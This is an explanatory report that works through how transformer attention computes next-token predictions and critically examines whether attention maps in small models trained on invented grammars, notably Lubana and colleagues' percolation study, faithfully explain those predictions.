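# Do Attention Maps Explain Next-Token Prediction in Small Transformers Trained on Synthetic Languages?

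## How a small transformer predicts the next token, and what an attention map records

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into predictions by combining information from different positions in the sequence. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and it is now the standard architecture for large language models. Attention is the operation that carries information from one position to another. For each position, it computes a set of shares, called attention weights, that determine how much the position takes from itself and from each of the others. Anyone with access to a running model's internals can record these weights and plot them as a grid of darker and lighter squares, called an attention map.

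People have hoped to interpret transformers through attention maps from the start. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and reported that many heads (the parallel attention computations inside the model) behaved in ways that seemed related to the syntax of the sentence. The hope looks best founded when a researcher invents a small language, trains a very small transformer on sentences from it, and then reads the maps as showing which words the model uses to predict the next one. Judging that interpretation requires knowing what the numbers in a map are and where they occur in the computation.

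### Tokens and the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens. In a commercial model a token is a word or a fragment of a word. In a model of an invented language it is normally one item of the invented vocabulary, with its own ID number. Take the four-token sentence "old man was tall". Given "old man was", the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, "tall" among them. Multiplying such probabilities along the sentence gives the probability of the whole, which Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, write as a product:

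Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = Q(x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁) × … × Q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Training runs the model on many sentences and gradually adjusts its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually come next get a higher probability.

A transformer makes these predictions at every position at once. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position, and the vector at position i predicts token i+1. So the vector at "old" predicts the second token, "man"; the vector at "man" predicts "was"; and the vector at "was" predicts "tall". When reading a map, it is easy to forget that each row helps to predict the word after the one that labels it.

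The model predicts the next token at every position at once. If the position of "was" could draw on the position of "tall", the token that follows it, the model could copy the answer. Transformers of this type therefore use a causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

### One attention head, with numbers

Before applying attention, the model looks up a vector for each token (its embedding) and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream x_i, the running vector at position i to which every later component adds its output. An attention head uses x_i in a short calculation, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains in the same order as this report.

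The head first multiplies each x_i by three learned matrices to get a query q_i = x_i W_Q, a key k_i = x_i W_K and a value vector v_i = x_i W_V. It uses q_i to compute the output at position i, and k_i and v_i to compute the outputs at positions that draw on i, including i itself.

Next the head compares the query of the attending position with the key of every position it may attend to. It does this by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the query at "was" is (2, 0, 1, 0), and the keys are (1, 0, 0, 1) at "old", (1, 1, 2, 0) at "man" and (0, 1, 0, 1) at "was" itself. The dot products are then 2, 4 and 0.

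The head divides these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. Here d is 4, so the scores become 1, 2 and 0. The division is only meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance d. In their model d was 64, so raw scores of about 8 would be common. They suspected that large scores leave the next step with almost no gradient for training.

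That next step is the softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For the scores 1, 2 and 0, this gives 2.718, 7.389 and 1, with a total of 11.107, so the attention weights are 0.245 for "old", 0.665 for "man" and 0.090 for "was". The weights always sum to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three would leave the weights unchanged. A large weight therefore means that a position scored higher than the others in its row, even if all the scores were low. To apply the mask, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

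So far the head has settled only the proportions. What it copies are the value vectors. If these are (2, 0) at "old", (0, 1) at "man" and (1, 1) at "was", the weighted sum is

0.245 × (2, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.580, 0.755).

A fourth matrix, W_O, maps this short vector to a vector as wide as the residual stream. In this example, the stream has three entries, and W_O maps any pair (a, b) to (a, b, a − b). The head's output at "was" is then (0.580, 0.755, −0.175), and the model adds it to the residual stream at that position.

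For all positions together, the whole calculation fits into two lines:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j W_O

Q and K hold the queries and keys of all positions as rows, and the softmax works on each row separately, after masking. A_ij is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The table A, for one head and one sentence, is the attention map. With some made-up scores for the second position, the map for "old man was" looks like this:

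| Attending position | "old" | "man" | "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "old" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "man" | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| "was" | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

Each row is an attending position, and each column is an attended position. The weights in each row sum to 1, but column sums can differ, and an early column can receive weight from more rows than a late one. The mask produces the zeros at the upper right. It also produces the 1 in the first row, for any sentence and even before training, because the first position can attend only to itself. The bottom row is relevant to the prediction of "tall", although "tall" does not appear in the map.

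### From heads to a prediction

Most transformers run several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention map. Vaswani and colleagues used eight because a single head has to combine everything into one weighted average. In the usual description, the model joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is the same as each head independently adding its own output to the residual stream. The outputs of two heads can therefore reinforce each other or cancel.

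A small feed-forward network, the MLP, comes after the heads. For each position separately, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero (some models use a smoother function), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, which is much of its appeal to people who want to know where a prediction came from. But the MLP can change how that information affects the prediction, and the attention map doesn't record this change.

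A block consists of a set of heads followed by an MLP. (Each block also rescales its vectors before these two parts, a step called layer normalisation, which the numbers here do not include.) Models stack blocks, with the output of one as the input of the next. By the second block, the vector at "man" may already contain information that a head in the first block copied from "old". The map still labels that position with its original word, "man", but a second-block weight on it applies to whatever the residual stream holds there.

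After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at each position by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the toy model has a single head and no MLP, and only "tall" and "ringing" can finish the sentence. Suppose also that the residual stream at "was" starts as (0.5, 0.1, 1.0). Adding the head's output changes it to (1.080, 0.855, 0.825). If the logit of "tall" is the sum of the first two entries and the logit of "ringing" is the third, the logits are 1.935 and 0.825, and "tall" gets a probability of 0.75. Without the head, the logits would be 0.6 and 1.0, and "tall" would get a probability of 0.40.

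The logits of larger models can be broken down in the same way. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes them as a sum with one contribution from each head, one from each MLP and one from the embedding of the current token. The embedding's contribution involves no attention. A model with no blocks predicts from the current token alone, so at best, as Elhage and colleagues point out, it reproduces how often each token follows each other token. In a small language, where "was" alone greatly narrows what can come next, the embedding's contribution could account for much of the model's success.

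### Languages with known rules

"Old man was tall" could be a sentence of a probabilistic context-free grammar, a common recipe for invented languages in this research. Such a grammar consists of a start symbol, some further placeholder symbols, a set of end symbols, and rules for replacing placeholders. Every rule has a probability, and the probabilities of all rules for the same placeholder sum to 1. Three rules make a small but complete example:

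- S → NP Link Desc (probability 1.0)
- NP → Adj Subj (probability 0.8)
- NP → Subj (probability 0.2)

To generate a sentence, the generator starts with S and replaces it with NP Link Desc. It then picks one of the two rules for NP at random, according to their probabilities. The result is Adj Subj Link Desc four times out of five, and Subj Link Desc otherwise. Both are strings of roles (an optional adjective, a subject, a linking verb and a descriptor) with no placeholders left to replace. Drawing a token for each role from a list can then give "old man was tall". With 20 adjectives, 100 subjects, 2 linking verbs and 100 descriptors, the three rules produce 420,000 different sentences. Adding a fourth rule, NP → NP Conj NP, and adjusting the probabilities would allow noun phrases inside noun phrases, so sentences could be arbitrarily long.

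"Context-free" means that a rule applies to its symbol regardless of the surrounding symbols. After "old man was", the token "was" already determines that a descriptor comes next, and the three-rule grammar permits all 100 descriptors with equal probability, so knowing that the subject was "man" doesn't help. For the subject to matter, the language needs a type constraint, a rule specifying which properties may occur with which entities. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) adds this constraint to a larger grammar that also uses the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Under such a rule, "ringing" can describe a telephone but not a man.

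In a synthetic language, the experimenter can work out exactly which earlier tokens bear on the next one, which nobody can do for English. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) make a more general version of this argument in *Physics of Language Models*. To show that a transformer's internals match an algorithm, one first needs a known algorithm for the task. There isn't one for most of the impressive things language models do, but there is a textbook method for context-free grammars.

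Known rules also make it possible to calculate the best performance a model can reach. Schulz and colleagues split the average training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real sentence) into two parts: the randomness of the language itself, which no model can remove, and the gap between the model and the language. With a known grammar, one can calculate the first part and subtract it from the loss to get the second. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, does this for the last token of a sentence. The inside-outside algorithm computes the best possible probabilities from the grammar, which give the lowest average loss any model can reach.

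Parley's grammar has only eight symbols at each level and three rounds of expansion, but it can generate 8 × 16¹³ sentences, or on the order of 10¹⁶, even counting only those in which every expansion produces three symbols. A researcher can draw fresh sentences at every training step and practically never repeat one, so memorising whole sentences cannot explain a good score.

The models can also be very small, though some invented languages need larger ones. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes transformers with one block, one head and vectors of four numbers, trained on five-token sentences. Each produces a single map per sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models with about 100,000 parameters learn a grammar derived from real English sentences to good accuracy. They considered that grammar too easy to be informative, so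 they built harder ones. Models much smaller than GPT-2 small fail to learn at least one of these. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps per sentence.

Suppose a researcher trains a one-head model on a language whose type constraints make the subject relevant to the next word. Given "old man was", the model predicts "tall", and the bottom row of its attention map has a weight of 0.665 on "man". With the numbers used above, the model does predict "tall" because of "man", but the map alone can't show this. Elhage and colleagues point out that where an attention head takes information from is separable from what it copies, and the map records only the first. If the value vector at "man" changes from (0, 1) to (0, −1), every entry in the map stays the same, but the probability of "tall" falls from 0.75 to 0.18.

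## The claim that a simple model has meaningful attention maps

Lubana and colleagues argue that because their model is simple, "we can expect the attention maps to be semantically meaningful". They trained small transformers on an invented language with type constraints to study emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability as a model trains on more data. A first version, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana et al., 2024), appeared at a workshop, and the full study followed at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The study relies mainly on accuracy and loss curves. The attention maps, and the argument for reading them, are in two pages of an appendix, and a mistake in reading the maps would not change the main results.

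### The invented language

The language has 900 entities, which are nouns that can act as subjects or objects, and 18,000 properties. Both are divided equally into ten classes, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Each entity is linked to a random 15% of the properties in its class, or 270. The rest of the vocabulary consists of 200 verbs, 20 adverbs, 20 adjectives, 3 prepositions, 2 linking verbs and 2 conjunctions.

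Every sentence consists of a subject phrase and a verb phrase. With probability 0.4 the verb phrase is a linking verb and a descriptor, and with probability 0.4 it is a verb, a preposition and an object phrase. In the remaining cases it is two verb phrases with a conjunction between them. The authors call a sentence descriptive if it ascribes a property to an entity, and relative if a verb connects a subject to an object. They give one example of each:

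- eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496
- eAdj16 subj102 adv9 verb64 in eAdj1 obj41

An "eAdj" is an adjective for an entity, and a "pAdj" is an adjective for a property. The relative sentence has the same form as "tall man slowly walked to small library". (The grammar rules in the paper contain no adverb, so the printed list must be incomplete.)

To turn a string of roles into a relative sentence, a program picks one of the 200 verbs at random, then an object that can undergo the verb and a subject that can perform it. In a descriptive sentence, it picks the subject first and then one of that subject's 270 properties. It only has to pick adjectives from the right group, and it picks adverbs, linking verbs, prepositions and conjunctions without regard to context.

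### The model and its maps

The model follows nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact implementation of GPT. It has two blocks with two heads each and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Training ran for up to 100,000 iterations, each with a fresh batch of 128 strings, for a total of up to 12.8 million strings. The model uses the same four heads for three tasks. It produces a sentence from nothing in 80% of the training data, puts a scrambled sentence back in order in 10%, and builds a sentence around given words in the remaining 10%.

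Performance improved in three phases. After about 100 iterations, the model began to produce grammatical sentences. At about 1,000 iterations, its accuracy at matching verbs with subjects and objects jumped from almost zero to almost perfect. From about 10,000, it became steadily better at matching descriptors with subjects, but reached only 30–35% accuracy.

Lubana and colleagues fixed a template, filled it 100 times with sampled tokens, recorded the attention maps every 1,000 iterations and averaged them. They did this for descriptive and relative sentences and show the results for five points in training. The following summarizes their descriptions, where "sparse" means that a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero.

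| Iteration | Descriptive sentences | Relative sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sparse pattern yet | No sparse pattern yet |
| 1,000 | First sparse pattern | First sparse pattern |
| 10,000 | Attention to the subject, but little of it from the linking verb or the descriptor | Pattern stable since about 5,000 |
| 30,000 | Much as at 10,000 | Same pattern, sharper |
| 50,000 | Much more attention to the subject | Same pattern, sharper |

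The authors also interpret the stable pattern in relative sentences, where objects attend strongly to verbs. They take this to mean that the model selects an object by looking at the verb before it. Verbs attend somewhat to the adverb before them, and adverbs attend only to the subject. The authors suggest this could be enough for the model to choose a verb that fits the subject.

### The argument in premises

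Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

- The model is simple.
- Predicting the next token correctly requires particular earlier tokens.
- A model that has learned the language will attend to those tokens.
- Therefore its attention maps will be semantically meaningful.

The paper states the premise about simplicity outright. It also says that the model, as it learns the grammar, is expected to attend to specific parts of the context to predict the next token. Particular earlier tokens matter because of how the language was built.

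The maps bear only on the expectation that a trained model attends to the tokens it needs. This expectation could have failed if the maps had stayed diffuse throughout training or kept changing long after the model had mastered the verbs. The authors correctly predicted that the pattern for relative sentences would change little after that point. This is a real test of the expectation, but a mild one, because they set no numerical threshold for how much attention to which token would count as success.

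They did not test whether the model's simplicity affects its attention maps. They varied the numbers of classes, entities and properties in other experiments, but recorded attention maps only in the base setting and only for this architecture. Without maps from a larger model trained on the same language, we can't tell whether the sparse patterns have anything to do with the model being small.

### Which earlier words a prediction needs

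For the premise that particular earlier tokens matter, no experiment is necessary. The sampling procedure settles which words a perfect predictor would use. Write s for the subject, v for the verb and o for the object. The program draws the verb first and then draws the subject and the object separately, so the probability of all three is

P(s, v, o) = P(v) × P(s | v) × P(o | v)

A model meets these words in a different order. It sees the subject first and has to predict the verb from it. By Bayes' rule,

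P(v | s) = P(v) × P(s | v) / P(s)

P(v) is 1/200 for every verb, and P(s | v) is zero for any verb that the subject cannot perform. The subject therefore rules out some of the verbs. By the time the model has to predict the object, it has seen both the subject and the verb, and

P(o | s, v) = P(s, v, o) / P(s, v) = P(o | v)

If "verb64" permits 40 objects, each has a probability of 1/40 whatever the subject was. Attention to the subject would look quite sensible at this point, but once the verb is known, the subject provides no further information about the object.

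The table below lists the dependencies for the relative example sentence. Its last column covers only the choice of a word within its role, such as which of the 20 adverbs appears, given that the next word is an adverb.

| Next token | Position that predicts it | Earlier word that narrows the choice |
|---|---|---|
| subj102 | eAdj16 | none |
| adv9 | subj102 | none |
| verb64 | adv9 | subj102 |
| in | verb64 | none |
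| eAdj1 | in | none |
| obj41 | eAdj1 | verb64 |
| end of sentence, or a conjunction | obj41 | none |

Only two of the seven predictions need a particular earlier word. The others need at most the roles of tokens, and usually the current token's role is enough. After a verb, for example, the grammar always has a preposition. The position of "eAdj1" is an exception, because subjects and objects share the same adjectives. To predict that an object comes next, the model needs some evidence that the verb has already appeared.

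The descriptive sentence has one dependency of this kind. At the position of "pAdj7", the model predicts "descriptor1496", and the choice depends on "subj5". No other word in the sentence can reduce the loss by a comparable amount. If all 18,000 properties can serve as descriptors, a model that doesn't use the subject can give the right one a probability of about 1/18,000, for a loss of 9.8 (in natural logarithms). Using the subject's class reduces the loss to 7.5, and using the exact set of 270 properties that belong to the subject reduces it to 5.6.

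The trained model's behaviour is also evidence that it uses these dependencies. Lubana and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to ordinary sentences and to grammatical sentences whose entities and properties did not fit together. When the model learned the type constraints, ordinary sentences suddenly became more probable and the mismatched ones much less probable.

### What simplicity contributes

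Only attention moves information between positions, so if a prediction at "eAdj1" depends on "verb64", some head must have carried information about the verb to "eAdj1". This part of the argument is sound for a transformer of any size. But it doesn't follow that the row for "eAdj1" has a large weight in the column for "verb64".

In a model with two blocks of two heads, information about the verb can reach "eAdj1" along eight routes. In four of them, a single head from either block fetches it directly. In the other four, one of the two first-block heads copies it to the preposition "in", and one of the two second-block heads fetches it from there. On these indirect routes, the row of "eAdj1" may have no weight on the verb in either block. Its large weight would be on "in", which has no bearing on the choice of object. A reader of the second-block map would probably conclude that the model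 had learned something about grammar, when it was retrieving the verb.

Simplicity does help, because it keeps the number of routes small enough to check. With one block and one head, there would be only one route, so the weight on the verb would have to appear where a reader looks for it. The model of Lubana and colleagues is small by commercial standards, but it is already too large for its attention maps to be read this directly.

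If the model's MLPs have nanoGPT's usual width, four times that of the residual stream, its two blocks contain about 390,000 weights, and two thirds of these are in the MLPs. The attention maps do not show how the MLPs affect the prediction.

### Which prediction a row helps to make

A more basic problem with the reading of the object's row is that the row of "obj41" normally helps to predict the token after "obj41", not "obj41" itself.

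After the first object, the grammar allows only a conjunction or the end of the sentence. Under the printed rules, the object phrase stops there with probability 0.7, and no further verb phrase follows with probability 0.8, so the sentence ends with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These probabilities are the same for all 200 verbs. The strong attention from objects to verbs, which the paper presents as evidence of how the model selects objects, therefore occurs where knowing the verb doesn't help predict the next token. The relevant row for object selection is that of "eAdj1", or that of the preposition when the object has no adjective.

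Attention from the object to the verb could still be useful. In 30% of cases, an object phrase continues with a conjunction and another object phrase, and the new object has to fit the same verb. A head in the first block could copy the verb to the first object's position, where heads in the second block could find it when predicting the second object. Training would favour this if it lowered the loss on longer sentences, and the pattern would then also appear in sentences that end after one object. But the attention would then help the model predict a later object, while the published interpretation is about the object already there.

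The adverb's row, by contrast, does help to predict the verb, and the subject is the word that narrows the choice of verb. Lubana and colleagues observe that adverbs attend only to the subject, which puts the weight where it can help with that prediction. Their explanation adds an unnecessary step, in which the verb attends to the adverb. The verb's row predicts the preposition, which depends on neither word. Attention from the adverb to the subject is enough to help predict the verb, provided the head copies something useful.

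The protocol and captions do not say whether each row is labelled with the token at its position or, as some researchers might do, with the token it predicts. The phrase "object tokens paying large attention to verbs" suggests the first convention, which is the usual one. Under the second, the row labelled "object" would belong to the position of "eAdj1", and its attention to the verb would match the table of dependencies. However, the row labelled "adverb" would belong to the position of the subject, so its attention would show the subject attending only to itself. Likewise, the verb's attention to the adverb would be the adverb attending to itself. Neither would bring information about the subject to the position that predicts the verb. One of the two interpretations therefore fails under either convention.

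The authors measure accuracy at the correct position. To test whether the model predicts "large" in "The fire was large", they give it the sentence without its last word and record the probability of "large" as the next token, as Lubana and colleagues explain in the published version. The model computes that probability at the position of "was", so an attention map meant to explain it should be read at that position too.

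### Heads, blocks and training runs

With four heads and 100 sentences, there are 400 maps per template at each checkpoint, and the authors also trained three runs from different random starting points. They write that they averaged the maps, but don't specify whether they averaged over only the 100 sentences or also over the heads, the blocks or the runs. Elsewhere in the appendix, they write that results are averages over three runs unless they state otherwise. Read literally, this would include the maps.

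The answer affects what a reader can conclude from the maps. Suppose that at "eAdj1" one head gives 0.9 of its attention to the verb and 0.1 to the preposition, and another head does the reverse. Averaging the two gives 0.5 for each word, a pattern that neither head has. The averaged map would look the same if both heads split their attention evenly between the two words, so it couldn't show whether the heads were specialised.

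Averaging the attention maps from the two blocks also produces a map with no single interpretation, even if each original map is clear. In the first block, a weight on "in" reflects attention to the preposition itself, but in the second it may reflect attention to the verb.

The numbering of heads within a block is arbitrary, so head 1 in one run may do what head 2 does in another. Averaging "head 1" over three runs can mix unrelated patterns unless someone has first matched the heads by what they do. Even for one head in one run, averaging over the 100 sentences tends to hide attention that depends on particular words, because the average keeps only what the sentences have in common.

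Averaging alone could not have produced the sparse patterns. No weight can exceed 1, so an average can show one column with nearly all the weight only if nearly all the maps in it do too. The adverb's row apparently shows this pattern for the subject. The doubt is greatest for moderate weights, such as the "non-trivial dependence" of verbs on adverbs.

### When attention changed and when accuracy changed

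The other evidence that the maps are meaningful is that they change when the model's abilities change. In the main text, Lubana and colleagues place the acquisition of grammar at about 100 iterations and add that the attention heads quickly come to "reflect the parse structure of a sentence". But they recorded maps only every 1,000 iterations, so the first map after the untrained model's comes about 900 iterations after grammatical sentences began to appear.

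By iteration 1,000, grammatical accuracy had reached its maximum for the first time, and the model had just learned, or was just learning, to match verbs with subjects and objects. A sparse map at that point could reflect either change. Attention between a verb and its object would fit both explanations equally well, because the grammar places the two words in the same phrase and the type constraints also link them. Maps from iterations 100, 200 and 500 might have separated the two explanations. The study also gives different times for the jump in verb matching, about 1,000 iterations in the main text and about 5,000 in the caption for relative sentences.

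The gap is wider for descriptive sentences. The paper reports that attention to the subject rises substantially after 30,000 iterations and that other measures change in the same range. But the main text says the third phase, in which descriptors begin to fit their subjects better, starts near 10,000 iterations. The model saw another 2.56 million training strings between those two points.

Moreover, the model was already using the subject to some extent at 10,000 iterations. Chance accuracy on descriptors is 10%, because a random property has one chance in ten of belonging to the right class. By the paper's estimate, memorisation could add about 5 percentage points. About a quarter of all strings are descriptive, so the model has seen 320,000 of them by iteration 10,000. If it must see an entity-property pair four times to remember it, it could know 80,000 of the 1.62 million valid pairs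 by then, or about 5%. This gives a total of 15%, which matches the observed accuracy. A model that scores above 10% must have some information about the subject at the position where it predicts the descriptor, so some attention must have carried it there well before the reported rise.

The caption suggests a possible solution. It says that from about 5,000 to 30,000 iterations, the model focuses on the subject when it produces the next token, although the linking verb and the descriptor attend to it only a little. Positions before the subject cannot attend to it. In a sentence like "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496", the only remaining positions are the subject itself and "pAdj7", which predicts the descriptor. If the early attention is at "pAdj7", the map contained the relevant weight all along, and the later rise at the linking verb and the descriptor is a separate development. If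 the template had no such adjective, the linking verb predicts the descriptor, and the delay is real, because accuracy began to grow while the weight that should explain it was still small. The paper does not specify which template was used.

A small weight may be enough. In the toy example with "old man was", a weight of 0.1 on a value vector ten times as long would contribute as much as a weight of 1 on the shorter one. The delay therefore doesn't prove that attention to the subject is unimportant, but it does mean that the size of the weight did not track the ability closely enough for a reader to use the timing of one to infer the timing of the other.

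Better evidence about timing seems possible, because the study includes a theory of when the third phase should begin. The theory treats every pair of entity and property the model has seen as a link in a network. Once there are enough links, most of the network suddenly joins into one large cluster (percolation), and the model can then infer valid pairs it never saw. If this is right, the number of iterations needed should grow with the square root of the number of properties. Lubana and colleagues found this scaling for descriptors when the model writes sentences freely. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, they found steeper scaling, with an exponent of 1.5 instead of the predicted 0.5. *The Emergence of Sparse Attention*, a 2025 study of small transformers trained on a variant of linear regression, also reports power laws for when sparse attention emerges.

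The models were trained on languages with up to 38,800 properties, but attention maps were recorded only for the language with 18,000. Suppose attention to the subject starts to rise at 30,000 iterations in that language. If the rise is tied to the ability to choose descriptors in free writing, it should start at about 44,000 iterations with 38,800 properties. If it is tied to unscrambling, it should start at about 95,000, which is still within the planned length of training. If it still starts at 30,000, it probably has little to do with either.

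## What "meaningful" and "explanation" can mean here

Lubana and colleagues make three different claims about the same attention maps. They write that the attention heads reflect the parse structure of a sentence, which is a claim about grammar. They call the maps semantically meaningful, which sounds like a claim about words. They also write that the model selects objects by analysing the verbs before them, which is a claim about what causes the prediction. A map could support the first claim but not the third, so each needs its own test.

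### Meaning without reference

A word in the synthetic language has a role and a list of words it can appear with, but it doesn't refer to anything. "The fire was large" is not about any fire. The lists still create something like similarity of meaning. Each entity goes with 270 of the 1,800 properties in its class, so two entities of the same class, such as "man" and "lawyer", share 270 × 270 / 1,800 = 40.5 properties on average, while two from different classes, such as "man" and "telephone", share none.

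Distributional semantics studies a word's meaning through its companions, the words that appear near it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of interpretability research, recounts how this approach became popular with the word vectors of the 2010s. Critics soon noticed that some interesting properties of these vectors had no bearing on how models behaved. In the synthetic language, a word has no meaning beyond what its companions capture. But a pattern could fit those companions without the model using it.

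"Semantically meaningful" can therefore mean that a map reflects roles (for which "syntactic" would be the usual word) or that it reflects permitted companions.

### Roles and type constraints

One can test whether an attention map depends only on roles by keeping the template and changing the words. "Tall man slowly walked to short building" and "tall telephone slowly walked to short building" have the same roles, but the type constraints forbid the second. If the map depends only on roles, it should be nearly the same for both sentences.

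That is not enough, because in a fixed template every role also has a fixed position. A head that always attends to the previous token would pass the test without responding to roles. In the example "eAdj16 subj102 adv9 verb64 in eAdj1 obj41", the subject comes directly before the adverb, and the adverb directly before the verb. Such a head would therefore produce two of the three links that Lubana and colleagues describe, from adverb to subject and from verb to adverb. Only the link from object to verb skips over other words. If the preposition also attends mainly to the verb before it, and the object to the adjective before it, a previous-token head is the simpler interpretation.

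Type constraints are harder to find in a map. After "tall man slowly", a good model should favour verbs that a man can perform, and after "tall telephone slowly" it should favour different ones. But the causal mask makes the row for "slowly" the same whichever verb follows, so the row can't show whether the subject and verb fit. And since a map doesn't record what a head copies, the two prefixes could have identical maps and different predictions. A map can therefore match the type constraints only in the weak sense that it connects two positions between which a constraint holds.

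Lubana and colleagues separated grammar from type constraints when they measured sentence probabilities. Grammatical sentences that broke the type constraints became more probable at first, as the model learned the grammar, and became improbable only later.

The paper does not report a similar comparison for attention maps. It says only that the tokens in the 100 sentences were sampled according to their roles, so it is unclear whether the sentences respected the type constraints. If they did not, only 270 in 18,000 descriptive sentences, or 1.5%, would have been valid.

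### Plausible and faithful

These tests compare a map with the language. Whether the map explains the model's output is a separate question. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the terms that most researchers now use to discuss it. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. The paper describes an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the more convincing highlights would appear with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

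Attention from an object to a verb is plausible because readers of English expect the two to belong together. Much of this plausibility comes from the labels. If the researchers had named the roles A to H, the map would have the same numbers and be just as faithful, but hardly anyone would find it convincing.

Even a claim of plausibility needs evidence from readers. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) showed 180 people an image classifier's predictions, and most of these people also saw some type of explanation. People who saw heat maps were no better at judging when the classifier would be right than people who saw no explanation. Despite the paper's title, the heat maps showed important image regions, not attention weights, so the result only casts doubt on heat maps as a way of informing non-experts.

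Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that tests of faithfulness use neither human judgements of the explanation nor human-provided correct answers. Researchers can easily break the second rule with a synthetic language because they have a complete table of its true dependencies. A map that agrees with the table shows the links a perfect predictor would need, but Lubana and colleagues' model reaches only 30–35% accuracy on descriptors. Strong attention to the subject looks equally sensible when the model predicts the wrong descriptor, and a faithful explanation has to account for those errors too.

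*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The importance scores must predict the effects of interventions on the model within a set tolerance, and the interventions must produce states that training has prepared the model for. Suppose the row for "slowly" has a weight of 0.9 on "man" and 0.05 on "tall". If these weights are faithful as importance scores, replacing "man" with another subject should change the probabilities of the verbs a lot, and replacing "tall" with "old" should change them very little. The second condition is easier to meet here than in English, because both replacements produce a normal start to a sentence in the language.

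### One explanation or several

An explanation could also be accurate without being the only one. In the toy model from the first section, the attention weights at "was" were 0.245 for "old", 0.665 for "man" and 0.090 for "was", and "tall" got a probability of 0.75. Moving all of the weight on "man" to "was" changes the weights to 0.245, 0 and 0.755. Most of the weight is now on "was" instead of "man", but the probability of "tall" is still 0.75. It doesn't change because the value vectors of "man" and "was" have the same second entry, and only that entry affects the choice between "tall" and "ringing".

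Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, searched for such alternatives in trained models. Most of their models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer gave the answer. The tasks included classifying reviews and medical notes, and answering questions about short texts.

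They first asked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures of importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For contrast, they also tested a simple encoder that processes each word separately. Where the table gives two numbers, there is one for each class of text.

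| Task | Recurrent, gradient | Simple, gradient | Recurrent, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Type of anaemia in medical notes | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions needing one fact (bAbI 1) | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
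| Questions needing two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The bAbI tasks are the closest to the synthetic language of Lubana and colleagues. Their artificial stories use a vocabulary of 40 words, and those in the first task average eight words. The recurrent model answered that task perfectly, but its attention still agreed poorly with the gradient, so a simple language was not enough to make attention match importance. Using the simpler encoder improved the agreement much more, although that encoder was markedly worse at answering questions.

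Jain and Wallace kept each trained model fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but other weights that emphasised "was" left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights that were almost as different as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was notes about patients with diabetes. A few words in these notes seem to settle the answer, and moving attention away from them changed it. A subject that narrows the choice of verb is more like those words than like one of many negative words in a film review.

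Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth about a model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a stronger objection, that testing one method by its agreement with another assumes the other is nearly perfect. This weakens the correlation results but doesn't invalidate them, because Jain and Wallace found that their two reference measures generally agreed much better with each other than attention agreed with either.

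### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a lower standard. They asked only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

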